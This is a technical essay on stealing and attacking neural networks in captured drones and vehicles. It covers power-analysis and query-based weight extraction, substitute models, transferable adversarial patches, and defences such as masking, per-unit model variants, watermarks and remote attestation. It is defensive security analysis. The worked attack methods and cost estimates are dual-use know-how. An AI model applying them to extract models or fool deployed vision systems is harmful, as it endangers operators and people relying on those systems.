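Both methods need the model to run many times. At 30 images a second, a captured unit processes about 2.6 million images a day. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes query limits, monitoring and deliberately altered answers for models served over the internet, but a captor with a unit on a bench normally faces none of these.

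### Finding one weight from power readings

Transistors use energy when they switch, so a chip's power use depends slightly on how many bits of a number are 1, or on how many bits change when one number replaces another. *Correlation power analysis* uses this to test guesses about a secret. It is an old technique for extracting encryption keys, such as the one in the Philips Hue lamps.

Suppose a chip multiplies a secret weight by inputs the captor knows, and the captor has narrowed the weight down to 3, 5 or 7. For each guess, the captor works out the product and counts the 1s in its binary form to predict the chip's power use. If the weight is 5 and the input is 3, the product is 15, or 1111 in binary, which has four 1s. The captor then compares the predictions for each guess with the measured power.

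| Input | 1s in the product if the weight is 3 | If it is 5 | If it is 7 | Measured power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 8.1 |
| 5 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 6.0 |
| 7 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 6.2 |
| 11 | 2 | 5 | 4 | 9.9 |
| Correlation with the power | −0.85 | 0.999 | 0.86 | |

The weight is 5, or possibly 10, because doubling a binary number only adds a 0 at the end. The attacker can usually tell which from the next step, where the chip adds each product to a running total, because 5 and 10 lead to different totals.

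Once the captor knows the first weight, they can calculate the running total and test guesses for the second, and so on to the end of the layer. The outputs of that layer are the inputs to the next one. A recording of the power used during one run is called a *trace*, and a real attack needs many traces because each is very noisy.

### Why networks are harder to read than ciphers

In *ML Models Are Not Ciphers*, Qaiss, Horvath and colleagues (2026) tested how well this works on a whole trained network. They simulated an ideal attacker who knows the network's layout and sees, without noise, how many bits change at every step. Such an attacker needs fewer than ten traces to recover an AES key, but even 150,000 traces weren't enough to recover every weight of an eight-layer image classifier exactly.

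One reason is rounding. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits and its running total is 412. Adding an input of 2 multiplied by a weight of 0.31 or 0.32 gives 412.62 or 412.64. The computer stores both as 413, so the two weights use the same power. Networks often run in 16-bit floating point, which also keeps only about three decimal digits. Qaiss and colleagues compared each weight with its nearest neighbour. At the second weight in a sum, the two gave the same total about half the time, and towards the end of a long sum they nearly always did. Attacks on AES don't have this problem, because AES scrambles its data so thoroughly that even very similar keys soon give different results.

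The other reason is that data vary less in the deeper layers. A classifier has to discard the differences between one ship and another, so its later layers produce much the same numbers for many pictures. Many of those numbers are exactly zero, and multiplying them by a weight gives zero whatever the weight is. The attack worked better with natural images than with random noise, presumably because natural images produce more variety in the deeper layers. A captured vehicle may well have suitable recordings on board.

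Most image networks apply the same weights at many positions across a picture. The researchers improved the attack by choosing, for each weight, the position where the input varied most. Without this step they could not copy VGG-11, a standard image network, even with 40,000 traces.

### A working copy takes far fewer traces

A thief rarely needs the exact weights. The researchers also counted how many noise-free traces it took to produce a copy as accurate as the original.

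| Target | Layers | Weights | Noise-free traces needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AES key, recovered exactly | – | – | Fewer than 10 |
| Small image classifier | 8 | 550,000 | 5,000 |
| VGG-11 | 11 | 9.7 million | 20,000 |
| ResNet-18 | 21 | 11 million | More than 200,000 |

VGG-11 and ResNet-18 have nearly the same number of weights, so the difficulty seems to come mainly from depth. Within VGG-11, 500 traces were enough for the second layer, 1,000 for the third, 2,000 for the fourth and 5,000 for the fifth.

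Rounding helps the captor because if 0.31 and 0.32 usually lead to the same total, it hardly matters which one the copy uses. Many networks also replace negative numbers with zero between layers, an operation called *ReLU*, which removes any error in those numbers. A captor who gets stuck partway can keep the layers already recovered and train the rest, which takes less data than training a whole model from scratch.

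Real measurements are noisy, so an attacker needs many more traces. When Qaiss and colleagues added noise four times as large as the effect of one bit, the small classifier needed about 200,000 traces instead of 5,000. At sixteen times, 800,000 were not enough. They matched their simulation to BarraCUDA, a 2025 attack on Nvidia's Jetson boards, and estimated that the noise in a real attack is 850 times the effect of one bit. At that level, 12.24 million traces recovered only 33.9% of the first layer's weights in a trained EfficientNet-B0 network, and 1.74% of the second layer's.

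At 100 runs a second, a captor could collect ten million traces in a little over a day, so time alone would not stop them. Recovering the whole network would take much longer. As a rule of thumb, the number of traces needed rises with the square of the noise, so increasing the noise from 4 to 850 would raise the small classifier's 200,000 traces to about 9 billion. Collecting these would take nearly three years on one unit, or three and a half months on ten. The failed attempt on ResNet-18 used over $5,000 of computing for 200,000 traces, and by simple scaling, analysing the small classifier's 9 billion would cost around $11 million. This crude extrapolation suggests that the cost of computing would stop most captors before the measurement time did.

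### What has worked on real chips

These results seem to conflict with earlier papers that report extracting weights from vehicle-type computers, mainly because the attacks had to do different things. The simulation that matched BarraCUDA recovered 85.76% of the first layer, but it used random weights instead of trained ones and gave the attacker the true values of all earlier weights. A captor would not have those values, so mistakes in earlier weights would carry forward to later ones.

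In *Kraken*, Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues (2026) attacked the Jetson Orin Nano, from the same family as the computer in the Zaporizhzhia drone. They held an electromagnetic probe over the chip, which has no metal cover, and targeted the Tensor Cores, the circuits that do most of a modern network's multiplication. These circuits run many calculations at once, which makes any single one hard to pick out, so the researchers modelled the combined energy of 32 threads working together. They also pooled evidence from different calculations that used the same weight. The network they attacked had only two layers. According to Qaiss and colleagues, three of whom also worked on *Kraken*, this attack too assumed that the earlier weights were known.

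Horvath and colleagues also detected signals from a desktop graphics card running a language model, from a metre away and through glass, though they describe that part of their work as exploratory. *Guess My Weight* (2026) presents another attack, which recovers one single-precision weight.

There are two reasons not to rely on these difficulties. A developer who adapts a public model may change only a small subset of its weights, so the captor has to extract only those. More importantly, many vehicle chips use 8-bit whole numbers instead of floating point. An 8-bit weight has 256 possible values, compared with about 35,000 for a half-precision weight between −5 and 5, and whole-number sums normally have no intermediate rounding. Qaiss and colleagues say such models may be easier to extract, but they did not test any. For a vehicle designer, this is probably the biggest gap in the evidence.

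### Training a copy from the answers

The simplest way to use a model's answers is to train another model, called a *substitute*, on them. The captor shows the unit many pictures, records its reports and trains the substitute to reproduce them. The captor can then choose more pictures for which the substitute's output is still uncertain. Zhao and colleagues cite work that used this method to rebuild object-detection and path-planning models for driving. The substitute's weights may be very different from the original's, but it can still help someone find pictures that fool other units.

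How much the captor learns from each picture depends on the form of the model's answer. *Extraction meets Distillation* (Biswas, Ojha and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes five forms: a label alone, a label with its probability, the few most likely labels with their probabilities, the probabilities of all the labels, or the raw scores from which the model calculates them. A label chosen from ten carries at most 3.3 bits of information, while ten 16-bit raw scores can carry up to 160 bits.

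A copy made from a model's labels alone can be poor. Biswas and colleagues rebuilt two classifiers of small colour photographs, and their copies agreed with the originals on only 56% and 58% of pictures, even though the researchers had given themselves access to some of the originals' internal values, which a real captor would not have.

### Calculating the weights from the answers

An attacker can sometimes work out a network's weights exactly, apart from differences that don't affect its answers. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov, 2020) treats this as a form of codebreaking, in which the attacker chooses inputs to a cipher and studies its outputs.

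The method relies on the sharp corners that ReLU creates. Take a tiny network with inputs *a* and *b* that computes

y = 3 × max(0, 2a + b − 4).

If the captor keeps *b* at 0 and raises *a*, the output stays at 0 until *a* reaches 2, then rises by 6 for each unit. If they keep *a* at 0 and raise *b*, the output stays at 0 until *b* reaches 4, then rises by 3 for each unit. The slopes show that the first input counts twice as much as the second, and the corners show where the neuron switches on. The captor can't tell whether the final multiplier is 3 or the network computes 1 × max(0, 6a + 3b − 12), but both give the same answers. In a larger network, the captor finds the corners that belong to each neuron in the first layer, calculates that neuron's weights, and uses them to work on the next layer.

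If the unit reveals only labels, the captor has to look for corners in the border between two labels, such as "rock" and "mine". To find a point on that border, the captor repeatedly halves the distance between a rock picture and a mine picture. Thirty halvings locate the point to within a billionth of the original distance, and the captor needs a great many points.

The table lists results for small networks and the time the queries would take at 1,000 a second on a bench and at 30 a second through a camera.

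| Network | What the attacker sees | Queries | At 1,000 a second | At 30 a second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One hidden layer, 100,480 weights (2020) | Raw scores | 3 million | 49 minutes | 27 hours |
| Small convolutional network (2026) | Raw scores | 1.5 million | 24 minutes | 14 hours |
| Four hidden layers of 16 neurons (2026) | Labels only | 5.3 billion | 62 days | 5.6 years |
| Six hidden layers of 16 neurons (2026) | Labels only | 106 billion | 3.3 years | 112 years |

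*Extracting CNNs in the Unknown-Architecture and Feedback-Agnostic Setting* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack on convolutional networks, the usual kind for images. Earlier attacks on these networks assumed that the attacker already knew the layout. This one works out the layout from the recovered numbers, because the pattern of zeros among them shows the size and spacing of the filters.

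The label-only results come from *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* (Ito, Miura and Todo, 2026). The copies agreed with the originals on more than 98% of inputs, though these inputs were random noise, not pictures. In *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* (2025), the same researchers argued that a single neuron that is almost always on can block the attack, and that finding an input that switches it off becomes exponentially harder with depth. They also proposed getting around this by recovering the neuron's weights from the next layer.

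Progress has been quick, but the test conditions are still far from those on a vehicle. Foerster, Mullins and colleagues (2024) note in *Beyond Slow Signs in High-fidelity Model Extraction* that the 2020 attack needs ReLU, high-precision weights and raw scores. Liu, Siproudhis and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating the Deep*, extracted almost all the weights of networks with eight hidden layers, where earlier attempts had barely passed the third. But those layers had only eight neurons each, and the networks calculated in 64-bit arithmetic. A vehicle's model may use 8 or 16 bits, which blurs the corners. If the pictures have to pass through a camera with 256 brightness levels, the captor can also halve the search range for any one pixel only eight times.

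A captor can combine the two approaches, because holding the system allows both physical measurements and queries. Qaiss and colleagues describe a 2026 attack by Coqueret and colleagues that uses electromagnetic measurements only to learn whether each neuron is on or off, which is much easier to measure than a weight. The attack then calculates the weights from queries.

### What a captor can see on a vehicle

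A captured vehicle doesn't normally display its model's answers, so the effort needed to recover the model depends on where the captor can observe those answers. Suppose a survey vehicle turns towards anything its model labels a mine. Someone watching the rudder learns at most one bit per decision. At 30 pictures a second, if the steering software waits for ten pictures before it turns, that is at most 3 bits a second. A car's steering angle reveals more than a yes or no, but the control software smooths it and adjusts it for speed, route and other sensor readings.

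Inside the vehicle, the accelerator must pass its results to the steering software. If it sends ten 16-bit scores per picture, someone reading that connection gets up to 4,800 bits a second, 1,600 times as much as from the rudder. The captor can also disconnect the camera and send in prepared images, which avoids blur and makes each query repeatable.

Protecting the weights does not necessarily protect these scores. On Tesla's HW4, someone who controls Linux gets only encrypted weights, but if the driving software runs on Linux, it must receive the neural processor's results in readable form. A designer who builds protected memory for the weights should also protect the connection that carries the scores.

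### Hiding the computation

*Masking* splits each secret into random pieces. A chip whose numbers wrap from 255 back to 0 could hide a weight of 5 by picking a random number, such as 201, and storing 60 as the other piece, because 201 + 60 = 261, which wraps to 5. To multiply the weight by an input of 3, the chip multiplies each piece separately and gets 91 and 180 after wrapping. These add up to 271, which wraps to 15, the correct product. Each piece is random, so an attacker who gets power readings from only one piece learns nothing about the weight.

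An attacker can still combine readings from both pieces, but this takes many more traces, and the designer can respond by using more pieces. *Double Strike* (2026) reports that masking overhead grows quadratically, so doubling the number of pieces roughly quadruples the work. ReLU is particularly hard to mask because the chip must determine whether the total is negative without putting the pieces together. Tsiatsikas and colleagues cite a survey that found masking infeasible on microcontrollers, and accelerators generally need new circuits for it.

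*Shuffling* does the multiplications in a random order. If a chip does 64 of them one after another, a given weight appears at a given moment in only one run out of 64. The correlation falls by a factor of 64, so a simple attack needs about 4,096 times as many traces. Accelerators do many multiplications at once, which leaves little order to shuffle but also produces noise. *Influence of Parallelism in Vector-Multiplication Units on Correlation Power Analysis* (2026) mentions an earlier attack that worked only on filters with one input and one output channel, and ran into difficulty with two.

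Designers have looked for something cheaper. A scheme called MACPruning randomly skips some of the less important calculations, but *Double Strike* broke it.

*No TPU Left Behind* (Kurian, Dubey and colleagues, 2026) presents a defence that works on an existing chip, Google's Edge TPU, without changing its hardware or firmware. The researchers train several deliberately different but interchangeable versions of each layer, and the device picks one version of each layer at random for every run. The defence is slow because the chip can't skip calculations, so for convolutional layers it computes every version and keeps one result.

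| Network | Versions of each protected layer | Time per run | Stored size | Training time | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small digit classifier | 2 | 2.2 → 7.5 ms | × 2.29 | × 1.85 | 96.6 → 97.2% |
| Small photo classifier | 2 | 2.2 → 5.7 ms | × 2.06 | × 2.39 | 72.4 → 71.9% |
| EfficientNet, first two layers only | 3 | 19.5 → 62.0 ms | × 1.04 | × 2.7 | 87.4 → 87.1% |

With the EfficientNet delay, a car travelling at 20 metres a second moves 1.24 metres per picture instead of 0.39. That may be acceptable for a survey vehicle but is hard to accept in a car.

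The protection is also uneven. Kurian and colleagues used a standard leakage score, which rises when measurements for one fixed input differ detectably from those for random inputs. A score above 4.5 counts as a leak. In the digit classifier, using two versions cut the second layer's score from 312 to 101 but the first layer's only from 155 to 152, because the input leaks there. Using eight very different versions brought most of the second layer below 4.5, but the first layer still peaked at 42. That test used 20,000 traces instead of 100,000, which by itself lowers such scores by a factor of about 2.2, so the improvement is real but smaller than it looks. The score also doesn't measure how many traces a thief would need. Each version is a working layer, so a captor who could sort the traces by version would have much the same task as before.

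### Giving away less, and running less often

An easier defense is to make the outputs coarser. The accelerator can release a label and a position instead of every score, or round the scores to a few levels. This helps a lot against exact extraction, since the label-only attacks above needed billions of queries. It does much less to stop the captor from training a substitute, which can learn from labels if the captor has enough pictures. The steering software may also need the detail, because a car should probably respond differently to a pedestrian detected with 51% confidence than to one detected with 99%.

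All these attacks need the model to keep running, so the designer can also make it stop. If the accelerator decrypts the weights only with recent authorisation from the operator, the captor gets only the runs left under that authorisation when the unit is lost. An authorisation that lasts a day still allows 2.6 million runs at 30 a second, more than the attack on the small convolutional network needed. Limiting the number of runs as well would stop a captor from getting more by running the model faster on a bench. An eight-hour mission takes 864,000 runs at the same rate, so the operator could authorise a million. The hardware that holds the weight key has to enforce the limit, because a captor who controls the main processor can remove a check in ordinary software.

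## Using one captured model against the other units

A captor who has extracted a model's weights, or trained a good substitute, can look for inputs the model misreads and use them against every other unit running it.

An *adversarial example* is an input that someone has deliberately altered to make a model misread it. Suppose a simple detector multiplies each of 10,000 pixels by a weight of either 0.01 or −0.01, adds the results to get a score, and reports a mine if the score is above zero. One picture of a mine scores 60. Someone who knows the weights can darken each pixel that has a positive weight by one brightness level and brighten all the others by one. Each change lowers the score by 0.01, so together they lower it by 100, to −40. The detector then misses the mine, although the picture looks the same to a person. Random changes of the same size would typically move the score by only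 about 1.

The same principle applies to real networks, though they are more complicated than a single sum. A captor with *white-box access*, meaning full knowledge of a model's structure and weights, can calculate how each pixel affects the answer, rather than having to estimate it from many queries.

An adversarial example *transfers* if it also fools a model other than the one it was made on. Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*, measured this on a Google model that identifies file types. Their attack worked 90% of the time on an identical copy but only 35% on a model retrained from a different random start. When they trained several stand-in models and attacked them all at once, the success rate rose back towards 90%. *Scaling Laws for Black box Adversarial Attacks* (2024) found a similar, regular rise for image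 classifiers.

### Printed patterns and moving cameras

A captor can't edit the pixels in another unit's camera, so they have to put a real object in front of it. The object must work from different distances and angles and in different light.

Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, studied patterns that hide cars from an aerial detector. When they inserted the patterns digitally, strips around the car lowered the detector's confidence by 86% on average, and a pattern on the roof lowered it by 73%. With printed patterns filmed from about 40 metres up, the roof pattern worked better, lowering confidence by 66% to 80%, while the strips lowered it by 57% in one test and 25% in another. Woo and Lee suggest that the strips depend on their exact position relative to the car, while a roof pattern moves with it. In a car park filmed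 from 60 metres, roof patterns lowered confidence by 25% to 79%, depending on the car and the light.

The physical measurements are credited to a 2022 paper by Du and colleagues. The detector, YOLOv3, is old. Some of the effect may come from covering the roof at all. In the digital tests, a random roof pattern cut a standard accuracy score from 56% to 20%, and the optimised one cut it to 6%. The physical tests compared patterned cars only with bare ones.

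Distance also affects attacks on pedestrian detectors. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (2026) found that its patterns worked best when the wearer faced the camera from 1 to 1.5 metres away. A car has to detect pedestrians from much farther away.

Vehicles also sense an object more than once. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested published attacks on four commercial car models. Of 30 combinations of attack, sign and car, two worked, a success rate of 6.67% compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers. Those two worked 100% of the time.

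One likely reason is that these cars remember a sign from the moment they detect it until they have passed it. To hide a sign, an attack therefore has to work every time the car looks. If it works 90% of the time and the car looks ten times, the chance of hiding the sign throughout is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. Making the car see a sign that isn't there is easier, because one success is enough. An attack that works only 10% of the time would succeed at least once in ten looks with a probability of 65%. (Successive looks are not really independent, so these figures only show the direction of the effect.)

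Wang and colleagues made their patterns on public models. A captor with the car's own model would presumably do better, but full knowledge of the model doesn't overcome the car's memory. When the researchers recalculated published results to account for that memory, the success rates of some attacks made with such knowledge fell from a reported 50–90% to 6.6% or less.

The best evidence on how useful a captured drone is to an attacker comes from *FlyTrap* (Xie, Fakih and colleagues, 2025). They studied drones that follow a person, and assumed that the attacker had bought the same drone and reverse-engineered it. Patterns that made the drone misjudge its distance scored 53.6% on average against the model they were made for, on a demanding measure that combines strict and loose definitions of success. Against other models, the same patterns scored 4.0% and a less specialised version scored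 13.1%. But Xie and colleagues also affected three commercial drones whose models they had not seen, so a low score against other models doesn't guarantee safety.

### VeilNN

If identical models make the same mistakes, an obvious defence is to give each unit a different model. *Model Exposure on One Device Endangers Others* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to do this called VeilNN. The paper considers an app that carries the same model on every device. An attacker unpacks the app on one device, reads the model and its defences in full, and makes adversarial examples to use against the other devices.

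VeilNN alters each device's copy in two ways. *Network cell obfuscation* adds groups of neurons whose effects cancel out, then slightly changes the layer's weights. *Layer assembling* splits layers, merges them, or adds new ones that together leave the data unchanged.

Rearranging the model's layers can't stop adversarial examples from transferring, because the rearrangement is meant to preserve the model's answers. If two networks give the same answer to every input, any input that fools one also fools the other, even if their structures differ. Rearranging the layers makes it harder to recover the original model, but any drop in transfer has to come from the changed weights.

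VeilNN's defence score is the share of adversarial examples made on one device that fail on the others. It averaged 49.19% over five kinds of attack, ranging from 43.74% to 57.71%, so about half the examples still worked. The paper also reports a best result of 81.19% without identifying the model or attack that produced it. Accuracy on ordinary images fell by an average of 3.29%. If that means percentage points, a vehicle that classifies 1,000 objects a day would make about 33 more mistakes a day, even without an attack. All the tests used digital images, so VeilNN's effect on printed patterns is unknown.

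A layer stretches its input by different amounts in different directions. VeilNN changes each of these amounts, called *singular values*, by a small random fraction. The paper supports the method with a formula in which an attack's chance of success is at most κ cos θ, where θ is the angle between the directions in which two altered models are most easily fooled, and κ depends on the task.

Suppose a layer has two singular values, both 10, and VeilNN may change each by up to 10%. The two copies differ most if one has 11 and 9 and the other has 9 and 11. The paper's formula for the angle then gives

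cos θ = (11 × 9 + 9 × 11) / (√(11² + 9²) × √(9² + 11²)) = 198 / 202 ≈ 0.98.

Changing singular values by 10% cannot bring cos θ below about 0.98 in a layer of any size, and random changes would usually leave it above 0.99. The limit on the attack therefore falls from κ to 0.98κ at best, which is almost no protection. If κ is 1, cos θ would have to fall to about 0.51 to match the measured results. That would require changing some singular values by at least 57%, far more than the formula assumes.

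The real overlap may be even greater, because VeilNN changes how far a layer stretches its input but not the directions in which it stretches. Two copies will usually stretch the same direction most, so the measured gain must have another cause. The weight changes in the tests were probably larger than the formula assumes, and small changes in many layers may add up.

### Retraining, randomness and ensembles

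Zhang, Chen and colleagues tested other defences in the same setting.

| Defence | Share of attacks that failed on other devices |
|---|---|
| VeilNN | 57%, falling to 35% as the attacks grew stronger |
| Separately trained models | 44%, falling to 30% |
| Randomised inference | 5% at most; under 1% if the attacker tried ten times |
| Adversarial training | 0% |

*Randomised inference* adds random variation each time the model runs, so an attack that fails once may work a moment later. A camera that takes 30 pictures a second gives the attacker many chances. Every device also randomises in the same way, so a captor can look for inputs that usually work.

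*Adversarial training* adds adversarial examples to the training data so the model learns to read them correctly. It scored 0% because every device still had the same model. But the score measures only whether successful attacks also work on other devices, not whether they are harder to find. A developer could still use adversarial training on each of several different models.

Separate training did nearly as well as VeilNN here, and other researchers have had much better results with it. In *Mitigating Adversarial Attacks by Distributing Different Copies to Different Buyers* (2021), Zhang, Xu and colleagues trained traffic-sign classifiers from different random starts. Only 5.4% to 7.8% of the adversarial examples they found on one classifier also fooled another. With classifiers for small photographs, as many as 27% did.

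The type of attack probably explains much of the difference in transfer rates. Zhang, Xu and colleagues used attacks that find the smallest change that fools the attacker's own model, and a slightly different model often reads such a borderline input correctly. A captor who can paint a conspicuous pattern on a roof doesn't need to keep the change small, so a fleet designer should plan for the higher transfer rates.

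The same researchers also tried adding a different decoy to each copy of one model to mislead anyone searching for adversarial examples. The best version cut the traffic-sign rates to between 0.5% and 8.4% and lowered accuracy only from 95.8% to 95.3%. Each copy needed 2 kilobytes of extra data and no training, whereas a separately trained copy they measured needed about 78 megabytes and an hour of training. The researchers assumed that attackers couldn't read the weights. A captor who can read them may be able to separate the decoy from the shared model.

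Developers can also train a group of models together and penalise them for making the same mistakes. Abdelnabi and Fritz did this in *What's in the box?!* (2021), then deployed the models separately. Attacks transferred less between these models than between adversarially trained models, or between models trained with a method meant to make an ensemble more diverse.

Joint training is slow because every model has to be compared with every other. Ding, Bhagoji and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Scalable and Robust Model Versioning*, found that one such method took over 100 minutes for each pass through the training data with eight models. An ordinary model took 35 seconds per pass, so eight trained separately would have taken less than five minutes. The developer also has to fix the number of models in advance and can't add another when one leaks.

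### When the captor holds several versions

A captor with several different models can look for an input that fools them all. Such an input is more likely to exploit a mistake that the uncaptured models share.

Ding and colleagues measured this effect by mixing different unrelated synthetic images into each version's training data, so that each would learn different quirks. From 50 such models, they chose a sequence of eight. On small photographs, an attack made on one version fooled another 19% of the time on average. An attack made on seven versions together fooled the eighth 75.2% of the time. That is close to the 77% chance that at least one of seven independent attempts would succeed at 19% each (1 − 0.81⁷), so the captor gets roughly the benefit of seven attempts from a single object.

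A filter that detects inputs made using the leaked versions cut the 75.2% to 22.5%. It works only if the operator knows which versions have leaked and can get the filter to units still in the field.

Decoys weaken in the same way. *Adaptive Attractors* (Zhang, Fang and Chang, 2023) reports that attackers' success rate against the original decoys rose in proportion to the number of copies they held. The paper proposes decoys whose strength varies with the input, and against these the success rate levelled off at around 15%. The attackers could again see only each copy's answers.

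The main danger for VeilNN is that someone recovers the original model. Attacks made on the original fooled 80% of the altered copies, compared with 46% for attacks made on another altered copy at the same setting. Zhang, Chen and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker might reconstruct the original by comparing copies from several devices, and layer assembling is meant to prevent this. They do not say how many devices an attacker would need.

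### How much variety is worth its cost

Suppose an operator divides a fleet equally among several models, and someone captures one unit. An attack developed on that unit works on every other unit with the same model and on some share of the rest. The table uses two values for that share, Ding and colleagues' 19% transfer rate and the 51% implied by VeilNN's average score.

| Different models in the fleet | Share of the fleet fooled at 19% transfer | At 51% transfer |
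|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 60% | 75% |
| 4 | 39% | 63% |
| 8 | 29% | 57% |
| One for each unit | About 19% | About 51% |

Most of the benefit of using different models across a fleet comes from the first few, but a captor soon collects a small set. If the fleet has four models, five random captures will expose about three of them on average.

Testing is the largest burden of using different models across a fleet. To be 95% confident that a model fails less than once in 10,000 times, a developer needs to run about 30,000 tests without a failure. Eight models would take 240,000 tests, and a separate model for each of 500 vehicles would take 15 million. No developer would run that many, so they would have to test a sample of the models and trust that the method of altering them never produces a bad one.

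The operator must also send more update data, because it can no longer broadcast one file to the whole fleet. It could send every unit the same original model with short instructions for altering it, but then any captured unit might reveal the original. With VeilNN, revealing the original would raise the success rate of attacks to about 80%.

Different models also fail on different inputs. One vehicle may recognise a type of mine that another misses, and a fix for one model may not help another. After an accident, investigators must find out which model was running before they can tell which other vehicles are at risk. These differences can be useful when two vehicles examine the same object, because if they disagree, the operator knows that one of them is wrong.

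I think two to four separately trained models, each fully tested, would suit most fleets better than a unique variant for every unit. The operator could keep another tested model off the vehicles, ready to replace one that leaks.

### Tracing a leaked model to a unit

A developer can also make each copy of the model slightly different. This difference, called a *watermark*, can show which unit a stolen model came from, but it doesn't stop anyone from using the model.

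Suppose the developer moves each of 10,000 weights very slightly up or down, following a secret random pattern that is different for every unit. When a copy leaks, the developer subtracts the original weights and compares the signs of the differences with each unit's pattern. The pattern of the unit that leaked matches in all 10,000 places, while any other unit's pattern matches in about 5,000 and very rarely in more than 5,200.

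Captors may try to remove the marks by averaging several copies, because an up in one cancels a down in another. Zhang, Xu and colleagues point out that people already attack watermarks in digital media by combining marked copies. Averaging weakens a long mark but doesn't erase it. With five copies, the average would still match each of the five patterns in about 6,900 places, enough to identify all five units. The captor can weaken the mark further by retraining the model a little or adding noise to its weights, but either may make the model less accurate. Training a substitute on the model's answers removes this kind of mark completely, because the substitute has new weights.

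A captor who only wants to deceive other units has no reason to publish the model, so the developer may never get a copy to examine. Zhang, Xu and colleagues suggest examining the adversarial examples instead. If each copy contains a different decoy, adversarial examples made with one copy should carry a trace of its decoy. They didn't test this, and a trace that is clear in a digital picture might not survive printing and weather.

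The operator usually knows which drones are missing, so marks are more useful for finding leaks that nobody noticed, such as a technician copying a model during a repair. Marking also requires a different file for each unit, because if the units added their own marks to a shared file, a captor might be able to take the model before it was marked.

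## Detecting a capture and cutting the unit off

An operator who knows that a unit is missing can make most of its secrets useless, often before the captor has read them. Four things have to happen:

1. The operator notices the loss.
2. It cancels the unit's credentials on its own servers.
3. It tells the other units to stop trusting the lost one.
4. It replaces any secret that the lost unit shared with them.

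How quickly a captured unit must be cut off depends on the captor. *DARPA* (Ibrahim, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2016) puts the time needed to open a chip and read its secrets at several hours to weeks. A captor who has practised on an earlier unit and has the equipment ready may need only minutes, as Roche did with Infineon's secure element. Cancelling the unit's credentials late is still worthwhile, because it ends whatever the captor was doing with them.

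### Attestation, and why a stolen key defeats it

Attestation lets a server check a unit's software from a distance:

1. The server sends a *challenge*, a random number it has never used before, such as 48,213.
2. A small protected program on the unit measures the software by computing its fingerprint.
3. The program signs the number and the fingerprint together and sends them back.
4. The server checks the signature and the number, then looks for the fingerprint in its list of released versions.

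Because the number is new each time, malware can't replay a report from when the unit was healthy. The measuring program sits in read-only memory, and the hardware lets no other program use the signing key, so malware can't sign a false report either. But it can delete itself just before a measurement and come back afterwards. The survey *On the Design and Security of Collective Remote Attestation Protocols* (2024) describes designs that measure at random times for this reason. The measurement should also cover the weights.

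Remote attestation fails once a captor has extracted the signing key, as the TEE.fail attack on server processors showed. The captor can then use a laptop to sign the next number the server sends, along with the fingerprint of the genuine software, and the server can't tell the reply from a real one. Measuring the software more thoroughly wouldn't help, because the captor can sign the expected result without running the measurement.

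A captured drone can still authenticate even if it stores no key. *Quantum-Resilient, PUF-Based, and Anonymity-Preserving Authentication and Key Agreement Scheme for UAV Networks* (2026) has each drone regenerate its secret from a physically unclonable function, but acknowledges that a captor holding the drone can run the function too. The captured drone keeps authenticating until the ground station puts it on a revocation list and the other drones start rejecting it. Attestation is therefore poor at detecting a captor, though it is good at finding malware that arrived over the network.

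### Attesting a whole group

Questioning thousands of units one at a time is slow. *SEDA* (Asokan, Brasser and colleagues, 2015) proposed having the units check each other. Suppose the operator sends a request to unit A, which passes it to B and C. B passes it to D and E, and C passes it to F and G. D and E report to B, which checks their reports, adds its own and tells A that three units are healthy. C does the same with F and G, and A reports seven healthy units to the operator.

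If every unit passes the request to two more, it reaches a million units in 19 steps. *SEDAT* (2021) reports that SEDA can check a swarm of that size in seconds. But the operator gets only a count of healthy units, so a count of six wouldn't show which unit had failed. SEDA's threat model also covers only software attacks. If a captor has B's keys, B can report three healthy units whatever D and E are running.

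*SANA*, a successor, reduces the dependence on units like B. Each unit signs with its own key, and the signature scheme lets anyone verify the combined result. Sharing keys across the swarm is much worse. In SIMPLE+, a protocol described in the 2024 survey, all units share two keys, so a captor who opens one unit can forge healthy reports for the entire swarm.

SEDA and SANA also need the network to stay nearly still while the reports travel, which a group of drones rarely does. In *ERASMUS* (2017), units measure themselves on a schedule and store the results until someone collects them. That suits a vehicle that is often out of contact, but it makes the clock a new target for malware. Malware that can set the clock forward can produce healthy reports with future dates and save them for when the software is no longer healthy.

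### Treating silence as a sign of capture

Ibrahim and colleagues observed that a captor usually has to switch a unit off or carry it away to attack its hardware. Their protocol, Device Attestation Resilient to Physical Attacks (DARPA, unrelated to the American research agency), uses this to detect captures. Every unit broadcasts a signed, timestamped *heartbeat* at fixed intervals and records those of the other units. If the interval is shorter than the quickest attack, a captured unit must miss at least one heartbeat. The captor can forge the missing heartbeat after extracting the key, but by then the other units have closed their records for that interval. The protocol works even if the captor takes every unit but one.

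Besides raising false alarms, the protocol does not cover attacks that leave the unit running, such as power measurements. Ibrahim and colleagues argue that people would notice the bulky equipment these attacks need, which is reasonable in a factory but not in a field at night. If a captor kept a drone switched on and within radio range while measuring it, the drone would miss no heartbeats.

The other weakness is again the clock. Ibrahim and colleagues found that their own protocol failed against an attacker who captured one unit and infected the rest with malware. The malware could change the other units' clocks so that a forged heartbeat that arrived hours late appeared to be on time. They concluded that each unit needs a clock that no software can change, which a cheap clock chip can provide.

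Recording every heartbeat from every unit also generates a lot of radio traffic. With 1,000 units, each round involves nearly a million records, and the simulated time was about 13 seconds. *Scalable Attestation Resilient to Physical Attacks for Embedded Devices in Mesh Networks* (Kohnhäuser et al., 2017) describes a protocol, SCAP, in which traffic grows in proportion to the number of units instead of its square. The heartbeat in SCAP is a secret group key. One unit, the leader, generates a new key each period, and another unit can get it only by proving to a neighbour that it has the current one.

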